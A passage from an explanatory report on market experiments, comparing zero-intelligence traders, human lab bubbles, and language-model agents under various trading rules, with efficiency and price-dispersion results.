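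Cliff responded with a slightly more capable program, the zero-intelligence-plus (ZIP) trader. It aims for a profit margin, so a buyer with a value of 100 and a margin of 20% bids 80. After each offer, it raises or lowers its margin based on the price, whether the offer was a bid or an ask, and whether a trade followed. The size of the change depends on its learning rate. For instance, if another buyer outbids it, it cuts its margin and bids more. Cliff and Bruten found that ZIP traders came significantly closer to human results than random traders did. Neither kind of trader bids above its value, so the improvement came from learning.

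*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) tested whether prices in human markets converge only because the range of possible prices narrows as traders leave. Sixteen students at a time traded for two to three hours. Without the students knowing, the software passed a buyer's value on to another buyer whenever it was used or left unused for two minutes, and did the same with sellers' costs. Supply and demand therefore stayed the same however many trades took place, and the range of possible prices never narrowed.

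The human traders' prices converged anyway. In the first market, the average price fell from 81 in the first hundred trades to 63 in the last 93, and the standard deviation fell from about 9 to 2.5. The researchers also simulated about 1.5 million trades between ZI-C traders. Those prices had a standard deviation of about 26, which did not fall over time.

The equilibrium is less clear in this experiment. The values and costs available at any moment implied a price between 55 and 60, but human prices settled somewhat higher. They were closer to an equilibrium calculated by counting each value and cost as many times as it came up during trading. Calculated the same way, the equilibrium for the random traders was 80, and their average price was 78. So random traders can get the average roughly right even though their prices do not converge. Brewer and colleagues conclude that people must have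 some ability beyond avoiding losses, but do not identify it. Cliff's ZIP traders and Gjerstad and Shachat's learning program suggest that it need not be very sophisticated.

### Where the ban sits in a market of AI agents

In a simulation, the researcher assigns the traders' values and can write the ban into the exchange's code, so Gjerstad and Shachat's point that an exchange cannot know those values does not apply. The researcher can also put the ban in the prompt, or rely on the model to have learned in training to avoid bad deals. Three designs from 2026 each handle a bid above the buyer's value in a different way. The third comes from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), in which three buyers and three sellers submit sealed offers. Suppose that in each market a buyer with a value of 50 bids 68.

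| Design | What the prompt tells the buyer | What happens to the bid of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Struski and colleagues | Never buy above your value | The exchange treats it like any other bid |
| Chupilkin | Do not bid above your value | The program lowers it to 50 |
| *Who Should Know What?* | A bid above your value is invalid | According to the prompt, it does not count |

When a buyer with a value of 50 bids enough to meet an ask of 66 from a seller with a cost of 65, the exchange that Struski and colleagues built completes the trade. The buyer loses 16, and total gains fall by 15. If their agents avoid such losses, it is because of the models and the prompt. In Chupilkin's market, the program lowers the bid to 50 and no trade takes place, so the agent's mistake has no effect on the efficiency score. The program also discards a buyer's decision to accept an ask above the buyer's value. High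 efficiency in his market may therefore be partly due to the code. Chupilkin keeps the models' original responses, so a researcher could count how often the program corrected them.

Lowering a bid also has a different effect from rejecting it. A ZI-U buyer with a value of 50 that draws its bids from 0 to 200 will bid above 50 three-quarters of the time, and Chupilkin's program would lower each of those bids to 50. The buyer would then seem to bid its value honestly three times out of four, even though it ignores that value. Anyone who uses random traders as a baseline for language models therefore needs to run the random traders through the same code.

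In *Who Should Know What?*, the prompt presents the ban on bidding above value as a rule of the auction. An agent that obeys may be trying to avoid a loss or just to submit a valid bid. The rule also forbids some profitable bids. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its bid and ask, so a buyer with a value of 50 that bids 60 against an ask of 30 would pay 45 and gain 5. The rule is therefore stricter than a ban on losses, and it removes one way of competing for a trade.

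The effect of changing the market depends on where the ban is. A ban in the exchange's code applies to any model that trades there, but not to the same model elsewhere. A ban in the prompt lasts only as long as the user includes it and the model follows it. A habit from training stays with the model in any market. Struski and colleagues could test for such a habit on their exchange, because it already accepts loss-making offers. If they deleted the ban from the prompt and the agents still avoided losses, the habit would have to come from the models.

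Outside a simulation, the exchange usually does not know what an item is worth to the user, but the user can limit what the agent may spend. If an item is worth 50 to the user and the payment system blocks anything above 50, the no-loss constraint works as the kind of settlement rule that Gode and Sunder had in mind. If the agent can draw on an account holding 500, only its instructions and training could stop it from bidding 68.

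## Price bubbles without speculative motives

Price bubbles, in which an asset trades far above its worth for some time, often before a crash, can form without speculation. They form in markets where nobody can resell, among simulated traders that never plan a resale, and among language models that only forecast prices and own no shares. A common explanation for bubbles, the "greater fool" theory, attributes the high price to traders' intent to resell for more. Paying $5 for a share worth $3 may make sense if somebody else will pay $6 tomorrow. Buyers in the auctions described so far have no such motive, because they keep what they buy and lose money if they pay more than the unit is worth.

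### A share whose value everyone knows

*Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) introduced the laboratory market that most later bubble experiments use. *Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Duffy and Ünver, 2003) describes one version of it. Nine people start with some cash and some shares, and can both buy and sell in a continuous double auction over 15 four-minute periods. After each period, every share pays a random dividend, which averages $0.12 and is the same for all owners. After the last period, the experimenters buy back each share for $1.80.

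A share's fundamental value is what it will pay on average if its owner keeps it to the end. At the start of period *t* this is

*D*ₜ = 0.12 × (16 − *t*) + 1.80.

A share's value was $3.60 in period 1 and fell by $0.12 each period, to $1.92 in period 15. Traders could see the current value on their screens. They had no obvious reason to trade, because a share paid the same to everyone. Three traders started with $2.25 and three shares, three with $5.85 and two shares, and three with $9.45 and one share, so each trader's holdings were worth $13.05. Allocative efficiency can't be used to judge this market, because moving a share from one trader to another creates no gain.

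People traded anyway, and in this version each share changed hands about seven times. Prices typically started below the fundamental value, rose far above it and stayed there through the middle periods, even though that value was falling. They often crashed near the end. Smith, Suchanek and Williams found bubbles followed by crashes in 14 of 22 experiments.

### Bubbles when nobody can resell

Traders who know the fundamental value might still pay more if they doubt that others are rational. Lei, Noussair and Plott (2001), in *Nonspeculative Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets*, tested this by making speculation impossible. Each person was either a buyer or a seller for the whole session, so a buyer could never resell. According to Duffy and Ünver, four buyers each started with $24 and four sellers with 20 shares. A share paid an average dividend of $0.10 in each of 12 periods and was worthless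 afterwards, so its initial value was $1.20.

Two of the three sessions still had a bubble and a crash. Many of the trades were also mistakes. The highest possible dividend was about $0.133, so a share bought in period 1 could never pay more than $1.60, and a buyer who paid more than that was certain to lose money. In the human sessions, 39% of trades were at prices above the most a share could still pay, and another 17% were at prices below the least it could pay. In more than half of all trades, then, either the buyer or the seller was certain to regret the trade.

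Lei and colleagues concluded that the traders' own irrationality caused the bubbles. They also argued that people trade so much in these experiments because they have nothing else to do. When the experimenters opened a market for another good alongside the no-resale market, bubbles became less likely but did not disappear. These findings do not rule out speculation as a contributor to bubbles, and Lei and colleagues did not claim that they do.

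However, Tucker and Xu (2024) argue in *Nonspeculative bubbles revisited* that a ban on resale, besides removing the motive to speculate, can itself push prices up. Sellers start with all the shares and buyers with all the cash, and every trade permanently takes one share and some cash out of the market. In the design above, buyers have $96 for 80 shares, or $1.20 a share. If the first 40 shares sell for $1 each, buyers have $56 left for the other 40, or $1.40 a share, before counting dividends. This increase in cash per share may lead buyers to bid more. The experiment above therefore shows that bubbles do not require speculation, but it does not separate the traders' mistakes from the effects of the unusual rules.

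### Traders that are nearly random

Duffy and Ünver asked how little thought traders need to produce a bubble. They started from Gode and Sunder's random traders and added as little as they could. In each period, nine simulated traders take turns in random order, and each gets five turns. On each turn, the program first decides whether the trader will buy or sell. The probability of buying in period *t* is

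max(0.5 − φ*t*, 0).

With the calibrated value of φ, 0.01674, the probability that a trader buys rather than sells falls from 48% in period 1 to 25% in period 15. Duffy and Ünver call this decline "weak foresight", because the traders act as if they know that the market will close.

The program then picks a price. It draws a random number *u* between 0 and κ times the current fundamental value, and mixes it with *p*ₜ₋₁, the average trading price in the previous period. A seller asks

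(1 − α)*u* + α*p*ₜ₋₁.

A buyer bids the same mixture, or all its cash if it has less than that. The weight α, calibrated at 0.848, anchors new offers to the previous price, which counts for about 85% of every offer. The calibrated κ is 4.0846, so *u* can reach about four times the share's worth.

These traders face what Duffy and Ünver call a "loose" budget constraint. A seller must own a share and a buyer cannot spend more cash than it has, but either can make a bad deal. No trader predicts a later price or plans to resell, so the greater fool theory cannot explain what happens in this market.

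### Why the price overshoots

The average of *u* is halfway between 0 and κ*D*ₜ, which is (κ/2)*D*ₜ. Suppose that buying and selling are equally likely and that cash limits do not matter. Buyers and sellers then draw their offers from the same range, so by symmetry the average trading price is in the middle of that range:

*p*ₜ = (1 − α)(κ/2)*D*ₜ + α*p*ₜ₋₁.

If the fundamental value stayed at *D*, the price would stop changing once *p*ₜ equalled *p*ₜ₋₁. Putting the same price *p* on both sides gives (1 − α)*p* = (1 − α)(κ/2)*D*, so

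*p* = (κ/2)*D*.

With κ at 4.0846, the price therefore moves towards 2.04 times the fundamental value, closing 1 − α, or about 15%, of the remaining gap each period. Duffy and Ünver set the price before period 1 to zero. If buying and selling stay equally likely, the price then follows this path.

| Period | Fundamental value | κ/2 times fundamental value | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.60 | $7.35 | $1.12 |
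| 2 | $3.48 | $7.11 | $2.03 |
| 3 | $3.36 | $6.86 | $2.76 |
| 4 | $3.24 | $6.62 | $3.35 |
| 8 | $2.76 | $5.64 | $4.61 |
| 11 | $2.40 | $4.90 | $4.81 |
| 15 | $1.92 | $3.92 | $4.53 |

For example, the price in period 2 is 0.152 × 7.11 + 0.848 × 1.12, or $2.03. A bubble begins in period 4, when the price passes the fundamental value, and the price keeps rising as long as it is below the figure in the third column. That figure falls along with the fundamental value. After period 11 it drops below the price, so the price falls and the bubble deflates.

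In the full simulation, sellers increasingly outnumber buyers, and some buyers run short of cash. Both effects lower the price. The average price starts 69% below the fundamental value, as in the table, but later exceeds it by at most 36% of the share's initial value, or about $1.30. In the table, the excess is already $2.41 in period 11.

Each added assumption affects the price path differently. Without the anchor (α = 0), the price starts near twice the fundamental value and only falls. With too strong an anchor (α = 0.95), it rises so slowly that it does not come down again within 15 periods. If buying and selling stay equally likely (φ = 0), the bubble is larger and trading volume does not decline, although it does among people. Duffy and Ünver do not report a run with κ = 2, but the formula above implies that the price would stay below the fundamental value until period 12 and never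 exceed it by more than about $0.30.

### How well the simulation matches people

Duffy and Ünver chose κ, α, φ and the number of turns to match the average price and trading volume in the human experiments. A close match on these measures is therefore unsurprising, particularly as the human data came from only three sessions. Comparisons with other markets are more informative. The table shows turnover (the number of trades as a percentage of all shares) and price amplitude (how far prices swing relative to the fundamental value). If prices go from 70% below that value to 65% above it, the amplitude is 1.35.

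| Market | Turnover, simulated | Turnover, people | Amplitude, simulated | Amplitude, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original market, used for calibration | 685% | 703% | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Single payment at the end, same settings | 741% | 559% | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| Constant fundamental value, same settings | 142% | 419% | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| No resale, recalibrated | 92% | 82% | 3.63 | 3.48 |

With the original settings, the simulation matches human sessions much less closely in new markets. In the market with a constant fundamental value, 95 of 100 simulated sessions had a bubble, compared with four of eight human sessions. Duffy and Ünver suggest that people may understand the simpler markets better and behave more rationally in them. If so, the random traders are a poor model of people in markets where people make fewer mistakes.

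Simulating the no-resale market required new settings, with κ at 3.51 and α at 0.6. The simulation then reproduced a bubble and a crash. It didn't need weak foresight to produce the crash, because buyers ran out of money. But 79% of simulated trades took place above the most a share could still pay out, about twice the percentage among human traders.

Smith, Suchanek and Williams found that the average price tends to rise after a period in which bids outnumber asks, and they took the extra bids as a sign that people expected capital gains. The simulated traders produce the same relationship without forming any expectations, so the relationship cannot show that people were speculating.

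### What the traders contribute

The simulation shows that a bubble is not in itself evidence of speculation. It does not show that market rules alone cause bubbles, although Duffy and Ünver write that their approach "effectively lays bare the importance of institutions". The height of the bubble depends on κ and its slow rise on α, and both numbers describe how traders choose their offers, which is behaviour in Vernon Smith's terms. The double auction's rules do not make a trader consider a price of four times what a share is worth, or base 85% of its offer on yesterday's price.

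Duffy and Ünver defend κ by comparing it to the upper limit on asks in Gode and Sunder's auctions, which was also arbitrary. But that limit hardly affects efficiency, the result Gode and Sunder cared about. In Duffy and Ünver's asset market, κ determines the price the market moves towards, and they chose it to match human prices, so the size of the simulated bubble comes from human behaviour.

Even the low starting price comes from an assumption about traders. With a previous price of zero, no offer in period 1 can exceed 0.152 × 4.0846 × $3.60, or about $2.24, so all trades in that period take place well below $3.60 under any auction rules.

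A strict ban on losses, like the one that made random traders efficient, would rule out bubbles. Every share has the same fundamental value for everyone, so if nobody bids above that value or asks below it, they can trade only at that value. Duffy and Ünver dropped the ban for this reason. As with the earlier ban, an exchange could enforce this one only in the laboratory, where it knows the value. The ban would also stop traders from buying an overpriced share to resell at a profit, which an ordinary profit-seeker might do.

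Testing the effect of rules requires changing them while the traders stay the same. Duffy and Ünver made one such change, clearing all standing offers after each trade, and it made little difference. Their other comparisons mostly changed the dividends or the length of the market, which are part of the environment rather than the rules, and these changes did matter. When the simulated market had a 10% chance of closing after each period, the fundamental value stayed constant and the traders did not foresee an end. The price rose to about twice the fundamental value and never crashed. Duffy and Ünver did not test this prediction on people.

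Human experiments provide more direct evidence that the same market rules can produce a bubble with one group of traders and not with another. Smith, Suchanek and Williams found that bubbles became less common as traders gained experience. Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, report that shared experience within a group was the only condition that had reliably led to trading at fundamental value.

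### Language models that trade shares

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha et al., 2025) ran a similar market with language models. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded in a call market for 30 rounds. In each round, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After the last round, each share converted into 14 units of cash. A share's fundamental value was 14 throughout, because 14 units of cash earn 0.7 in interest per round, the same as the average dividend.

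Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model in each market. They compared these with 19 human markets, which averaged 18 people each. The trading rules were the same in every market, so only the agents varied. The typical gap between the price and 14, given below, is the square root of the mean squared error they report.

| Traders | Typical gap from 14 | Price pattern |
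|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large 24.11 | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise without a crash |
| People (average price path) | 20.7 | Large bubble |

The average price in the human markets was 31.31, more than twice the fundamental value of 14. Even the least accurate language model stayed much closer to that value. The prompt may have helped, since it stated the final payment of 14 and warned agents about paying more near the end. But people received the same warning, so the warning alone cannot explain the difference. People also had only 20 seconds to enter orders each round, while the models had no such deadline.

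These results suggest that language models make asset markets calmer, but they come from six models that are old by 2026 standards. In more recent experiments with a different kind of market, some models produced larger bubbles than people do.

### Forecasts that move the price

In these experiments, each agent acts as an adviser and forecasts the price of a share or some other good. A formula turns the average forecast into the actual price, and agents earn more the closer their forecasts are to that price. No agent trades, owns the good or gains from a high price.

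del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, varied both the formula and the agents. Six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, in versions from November 2023, forecast prices for 50 periods. In one market, high forecasts raise the price, as when investors buy a share that they expect to go up. In the other, high forecasts lower it, as when farmers who expect a high price grow too much. If *f* is the average forecast, the two formulas, leaving out a small random term, are

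*p* = (20/21)(*f* + 3) and *p* = (20/21)(123 − *f*).

Both markets have an equilibrium at 60, since a forecast of 60 leads to a price of 60. But if all agents forecast 102, the price is 100 in the first market and 20 in the second. Agents in the first market are off by only 2 and earn 1,194 of a possible 1,300 points, while those in the second are off by 82 and earn nothing. A shared error can therefore last a long time in the first market, while the second corrects it at once.

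The language models responded to this difference much as people do. When high forecasts raised the price, both models tended to forecast that recent trends would continue, and GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings. When high forecasts lowered the price, neither model followed trends. GPT-4 markets reached equilibrium in 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 markets in about 25, compared with about 10 for people. The formula mattered, but the prompts also described each type of market to the agents, so part of the change in behaviour may come from the description rather than the prices the agents saw.

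The outcome also depended on the agents. In the market where high forecasts raised the price, GPT-4 settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 swung widely under the same formula. GPT-4's result depended on memory, because it failed to converge in either market when it could see only its previous response.

One of GPT-3.5's bubbles ended by accident. As the price was rising, an agent lowered its forecast by 2.5 even though it wrote that it expected a further increase. The rise stopped, other agents started to forecast lower prices, and the price began to fall. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the low forecast to the randomness built into the model's output.

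### Fifteen models under one pricing formula

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) varied the agents much more widely and kept the pricing formula fixed. It tested 15 language models in markets of six agents over 50 periods, repeating a human experiment that Cars Hommes and his co-authors published in 2008. Each agent advises a pension fund by forecasting the price of a share. The price in each period equals the sum of the average forecast for the next period and a dividend of 3, divided by 1.05 to account for 5% interest. The fundamental value is again 60. Agents know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula, and they cannot forecast a price above 1,000.

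This formula allows a bubble even if every forecast is correct. Suppose all six agents expect a price of 165 next period. The current price is then (165 + 3)/1.05, or 160. If they then expect 170.25, the next price is 165, as they forecast. The gap between the price and 60 grows by 5% per period, here from 100 to 105, until forecasts reach the limit. Rewarding accuracy is therefore not enough to keep the price at 60.

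Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300 for at least three periods in a row. The table shows some of their results for markets with one type of agent.

| Agents | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 430 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 425 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 255 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 204 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 187 |
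| o3 | 6 | 100% | 145 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 0% | 76 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 |

Five models produced bubbles, three kept the price at or very near 60, and the other seven had no bubbles but made biased forecasts. All faced the same formula and the same reward, so the differences came from the models. Saxena and colleagues call most of the bubbles "speculative", but they use the word for a gap that grows faster than 5% per period, whether or not an agent hoped to profit from resale.

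The clearest test changed only whether Qwen3-14B wrote out its reasoning before answering. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. Telling the agents to look for accelerating trends, with reasoning still off, produced bubbles in 52% of another 40 runs. Reasoning made this market less stable, probably because it let the agents project a curved trend instead of a straight line. Across models, bubbles came mostly from moderately capable ones that extrapolated aggressively. The most capable models tended to calculate the fundamental value and forecast that.

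Some of the models that produced few or no bubbles may have recognised the experiment. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could identify the 2008 paper from its instructions, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the pricing formula, which was not in its prompt. Recognition does not explain the whole pattern, because o3 also identified the paper but produced a bubble in every run.

### Calm agents in mixed markets

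A model that keeps prices stable when it trades only with copies of itself may behave differently when it trades with other models. Saxena and colleagues put six different models into one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six produced bubbles when trading only with their own copies, but the mixed market had a bubble in about half of the runs. In 12% of the runs, the price stayed fairly stable for 25 periods before a bubble formed. When Henning and colleagues mixed their six models, one of three markets had a visible bubble.

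To see how the calm models contributed, Saxena and colleagues placed one of them in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Both Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini began by forecasting 60, found that this earned less than it could, and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini followed it cautiously, and bubbles took 9.2 periods to peak, compared with 6.6 in a market of six Qwen3-14B agents. Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the others' forecasts, and bubbles peaked after 6.1 periods and collapsed faster.

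Gemini-3-Flash earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen3-14B agents in the same market. GPT-5 Mini earned 320. Gemini-3-Flash therefore made the market more volatile by forecasting it better, even though its reward for accuracy gave it no incentive to create a bubble. This behaviour did not appear among its own copies, where it forecast exactly 60. Testing a model only against itself can therefore miss a large part of its policy.

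These results come from a single mixture of six models. Mixing models does not always make the outcome unpredictable, since markets with five Qwen3-14B agents had bubbles in every run.

### When every agent reads the same commentary

Agents can also move a price away from its fundamental value because they all have the same wrong information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which language models trade alongside programs that place random orders. The price rises when agents buy more than they sell and falls when they sell more. The fundamental value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and drops to 90 after two thirds. The experiments vary the agents and their information but keep the trading rules fixed.

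When language models received an accurate but noisy signal of the fundamental value, the price stayed closer to that value as their share of the traders grew. In a market with no random traders, the average error was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini had the smallest error because it placed the largest orders in response to gaps between the price and the value.

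Every agent then received eight comments per round, all saying that the signal was 25–30% too high and telling agents to use a lower estimate. In markets made up entirely of language models, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Agents sold shares that were already too cheap, either because they believed the comments or because they simply followed the instructions, and neither reason requires a speculative motive.

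Random traders do less damage because their mistakes tend to cancel out. Shared mistakes do not. Suppose each agent's orders contain an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error among *N* agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. With 100 agents, the variance is still about 0.010, compared with 0.0002 if the errors were independent.

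The claim that better models create more risk rests on a separate test, in which seven models responded to 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's orders that the gap between price and fundamental value could explain, and compared what was left. The remainders were more similar among more capable models, even when the models came from different companies. However, the 21 pairs in the analysis all come from the same seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be. The market simulations used only three language models, each in a separate market. In the misinformation test, Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. That order fits the claim, but three models are too few to establish it.

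## The same language models under different trading rules

Chupilkin changed the trading rules, which most of the bubble experiments kept fixed while changing the agents. He ran the market with four buyers and four sellers under five institutions, with the same values, costs and payoff instructions in each. The agents were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model traded in 10 separate five-period markets under each institution.

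### Five institutions, one market

Three of the institutions are the call market, the double auction and the posted-offer market. The posted-bid market reverses the posted-offer market, so buyers name take-it-or-leave-it prices and sellers choose among them. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs each buyer with a random seller. Each makes one proposal, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The table shows allocative efficiency, with the number of trades in the last column. The efficient number of trades is three.

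| Institution | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Sonnet | Gemini | Average | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Posted offers | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Posted bids | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% | 1.91 |

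The call market does best on average because its program finds the right partners, and agents only have to make offers close enough to their true values and costs.

The posted-price markets lose gains mainly through missed trades. Suppose each seller asks 5 more than its cost, so the asks are 35, 50, 70 and 90. Every buyer does best by choosing the ask of 35, but that seller has only one unit, so three buyers get nothing. If chance decides who gets the unit, the average gain is 47.5 out of 120, or 40%. The language models did better, but completed only about half of the efficient trades.

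The double auction had almost as many trades as the call market, but the average gain per trade was only about 35, compared with about 42. Either some of the traders with the most to gain did not trade, or traders who should have stayed out took the place of others who had more to gain.

In bargaining, some of the loss comes from the pairing rule alone. Each buyer has a one-in-four chance of meeting each seller. The gains from all possible profitable pairs add up to 405, so agents who always offered their true value or cost would realise 405/4, or about 101, per period on average, which is 84% of the maximum. In the call market, the same agents would reach 100%. About half of the 32-point gap between the two institutions would exist even with honest agents. The rest depends on how the agents bid and on the rule that a pair whose offers fail to meet cannot look for other partners. Gemini's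 81% in bargaining is close to the most that random pairing allows.

The trading rules also determined which side gained more. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices and 14.3% when buyers did. The side that posted prices made generous offers, which benefited the side that chose among them. In Smith's 1964 experiment with people, the side that could not make offers also did better, but its advantage was smaller. Sellers never named a price in the posted-bid market, even if an observer who saw only its high prices might blame them on greedy sellers.

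### Splitting the variation between rules and models

Chupilkin concludes that changing the rules matters about as much as switching between very different models. The split below, calculated for this report from his 20 averages, is a rough check of that conclusion.

The overall average is 69.8%. The squared differences between the 20 averages and 69.8 add up to a total variation of 6,905. Differences between the five institution averages account for 2,234 of this, and differences between the four model averages account for 1,510. The remaining 3,161 is the interaction, the part that appears only in particular combinations of model and rules.

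| Source of variation | All four models | Without Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | 32% | 59% |
| Model | 22% | 33% |
| Interaction | 46% | 8% |

Gemini in the double auction is the clearest example of an interaction between model and trading rules. Double auctions score 1.7 points above the overall average and Gemini scores 1.0 below it, so adding the two effects gives a predicted efficiency of about 70.5%, but the actual figure is 35.2%. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5 in the same auction raises efficiency to 89.1%, and moving Gemini to the call market raises it to 100%. Since either change removes the problem, the shortfall can't be attributed to the model alone or the auction alone.

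These percentages include sampling noise, because each average comes from only 10 markets. Noise tends to inflate the interaction most. If neither the rules nor the models made any difference, about 63% of the variation would fall there by chance. But the interaction is small among the other three models, which suggests the noise is modest and most of the 46% reflects Gemini's unusual results.

The percentages also depend on which models and institutions are in the experiment. Among the three models other than Gemini, the rules mattered almost twice as much as the choice of model. Adding Gemini, which bargains well but trades badly in double auctions, made the interaction between model and rules the largest share.

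### A double auction that runs out of time

Struski and colleagues used one set of trading rules, the double auction, and compared three models with the people in Smith's first session. As in that session, there were 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and the equilibrium was six trades at $2.00. Values and costs ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Each model played all 22 traders in 10 runs of five rounds.

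They measured price dispersion as the standard deviation of trading prices around the equilibrium price of $2.00, as a percentage of that price. A dispersion of 11.7% therefore means that prices were typically about 23 cents away from equilibrium.

| Traders | Trades, first and last round | Price dispersion, first and last round | Efficiency across rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 and 6.2 | 27.6 and 11.7 | 79–91% |
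| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 and 4.1 | 24.7 and 28.1 | 58–83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 and 3.5 | 20.1 and 15.6 | 36–67% |
| People | 5 and 6 | 11.8 and 3.5 | Not reported |

No model's prices came as close to equilibrium as people's did, and only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily, as people did in the human session. Its average price was still $2.13 in the last round. Supply and demand are symmetric in this market, so neither side has a built-in advantage, and prices above the $2.00 equilibrium must come from a difference in how the model buys and sells. However, the human figures come from a single session, while each model's figures are averages of 10 runs.

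GPT-5.4 lost gains because its agents were unwilling to meet the other side's price. In all three markets, most agents improved on the standing offer one cent at a time. Gemini agents accepted the other side's offer when the gap between the best bid and the best ask was around 50 cents, while GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until it was almost zero. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, closing the gap in one-cent steps takes 100 turns. A round has only 300 turns, enough for three trades at that pace, and GPT-5.4 completed about that many.

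Missing trades account for only part of the lost gains. The three best trades in this market would realise 80% of the possible gains, and the two best 60%. GPT-5.4 averaged three trades per round but only 53% efficiency, which suggests that the traders with the most to gain often did not trade. Gemini's agents accepted offers more readily than the others, yet their efficiency was lower in every later round than in the first, so unwillingness to accept offers does not explain their results either.

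The 300-turn limit complicates the comparison. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might produce more trades, but argue that slow convergence is itself a drawback. The limit is also a market rule, so GPT-5.4's low efficiency results from both patient agents and a short round. The prompt mentions a cap on orders without giving the number, so an agent could not work out how long it could safely wait. It also tells buyers to buy at the "lowest possible price", which may encourage one-cent bidding. A test with longer rounds, or with a countdown in the prompt, would show how much of the lost efficiency comes from the limit.

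The larger model did better than the smaller one in Chupilkin's double auction (GPT-5 against GPT-5 mini) but much worse in this one (GPT-5.4 against GPT-5.4 mini). The model versions and the traders in the markets also differ, so several explanations are possible. One is that an agent with only one turn per period cannot use it to hold out for a slightly better price.

### Would random traders do better?

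Gode and Sunder's random ZI-C traders averaged 98.7% efficiency, well above any language model in a double auction covered here. The markets differ, and neither Chupilkin nor Struski and colleagues ran random traders in their own market, so the comparison can't establish that profit-seeking models trade worse than chance.

ZI-C traders would probably beat GPT-5.4 in the 300-turn market. With 22 agents, each gets about 14 turns if nobody trades, and random offers can cross the gap between bids and asks at once instead of narrowing it by a cent. If asks can go up to $4, one random bid from the highest-value buyer has a 30% chance of meeting one random ask from the lowest-cost seller.

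In bilateral bargaining, by contrast, the language models beat random (ZI-C) traders, averaging 56.4% efficiency. Each agent makes only one proposal, so the crossing formula gives the ZI-C traders' expected efficiency exactly. It is about 18% if sellers draw asks up to 100, and 7% if they draw up to 200. Whether a model beats random traders thus depends heavily on how many chances the rules give each trader.

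A simulated electricity market with a random baseline fits this pattern. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026), ten households with solar panels sold power to ten others over 100 rounds. Anyone who failed to trade could buy from the grid at 20 cents per unit or sell to it at 10 cents. Each agent submitted one sealed offer per round, and all trades used the same price.

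Random bidders should complete half of the possible trades on average in this market, because the power effectively goes to the ten highest of the 20 offers, and on average half of those ten would come from buyers. GPT-5 mini agents traded more than random bidders throughout, and more than a simple learning algorithm until it caught up after about 40 rounds.

The price among GPT-5 mini agents rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. Supply and demand are both ten units at every price between 10 and 20, so 18 is inside the competitive band. It is also a Nash outcome in the usual sense, because if all 20 agents offer 18, a buyer that bids less or a seller that asks more fails to trade. Lotfi and colleagues, however, put the Nash price at 15 and describe the rise as a move above it. The rise moved money from buyers to sellers without reducing the number of trades. Lotfi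 and colleagues attribute it to sellers seeing recent prices and inferring that buyers would pay more to avoid the grid price, but they did not test this by hiding the price history.

Comparisons with other simple programs are also mixed. *BLAST* (2026) compares language models with a rule-based program in simulated markets for radio spectrum. In one scenario, the language models were less efficient than the program in direct sales but more efficient (64.9% against 55.4%) in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. In another scenario, they were slightly less efficient in second-price auctions too (71% against 75%).

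### Newer models that know each other's values

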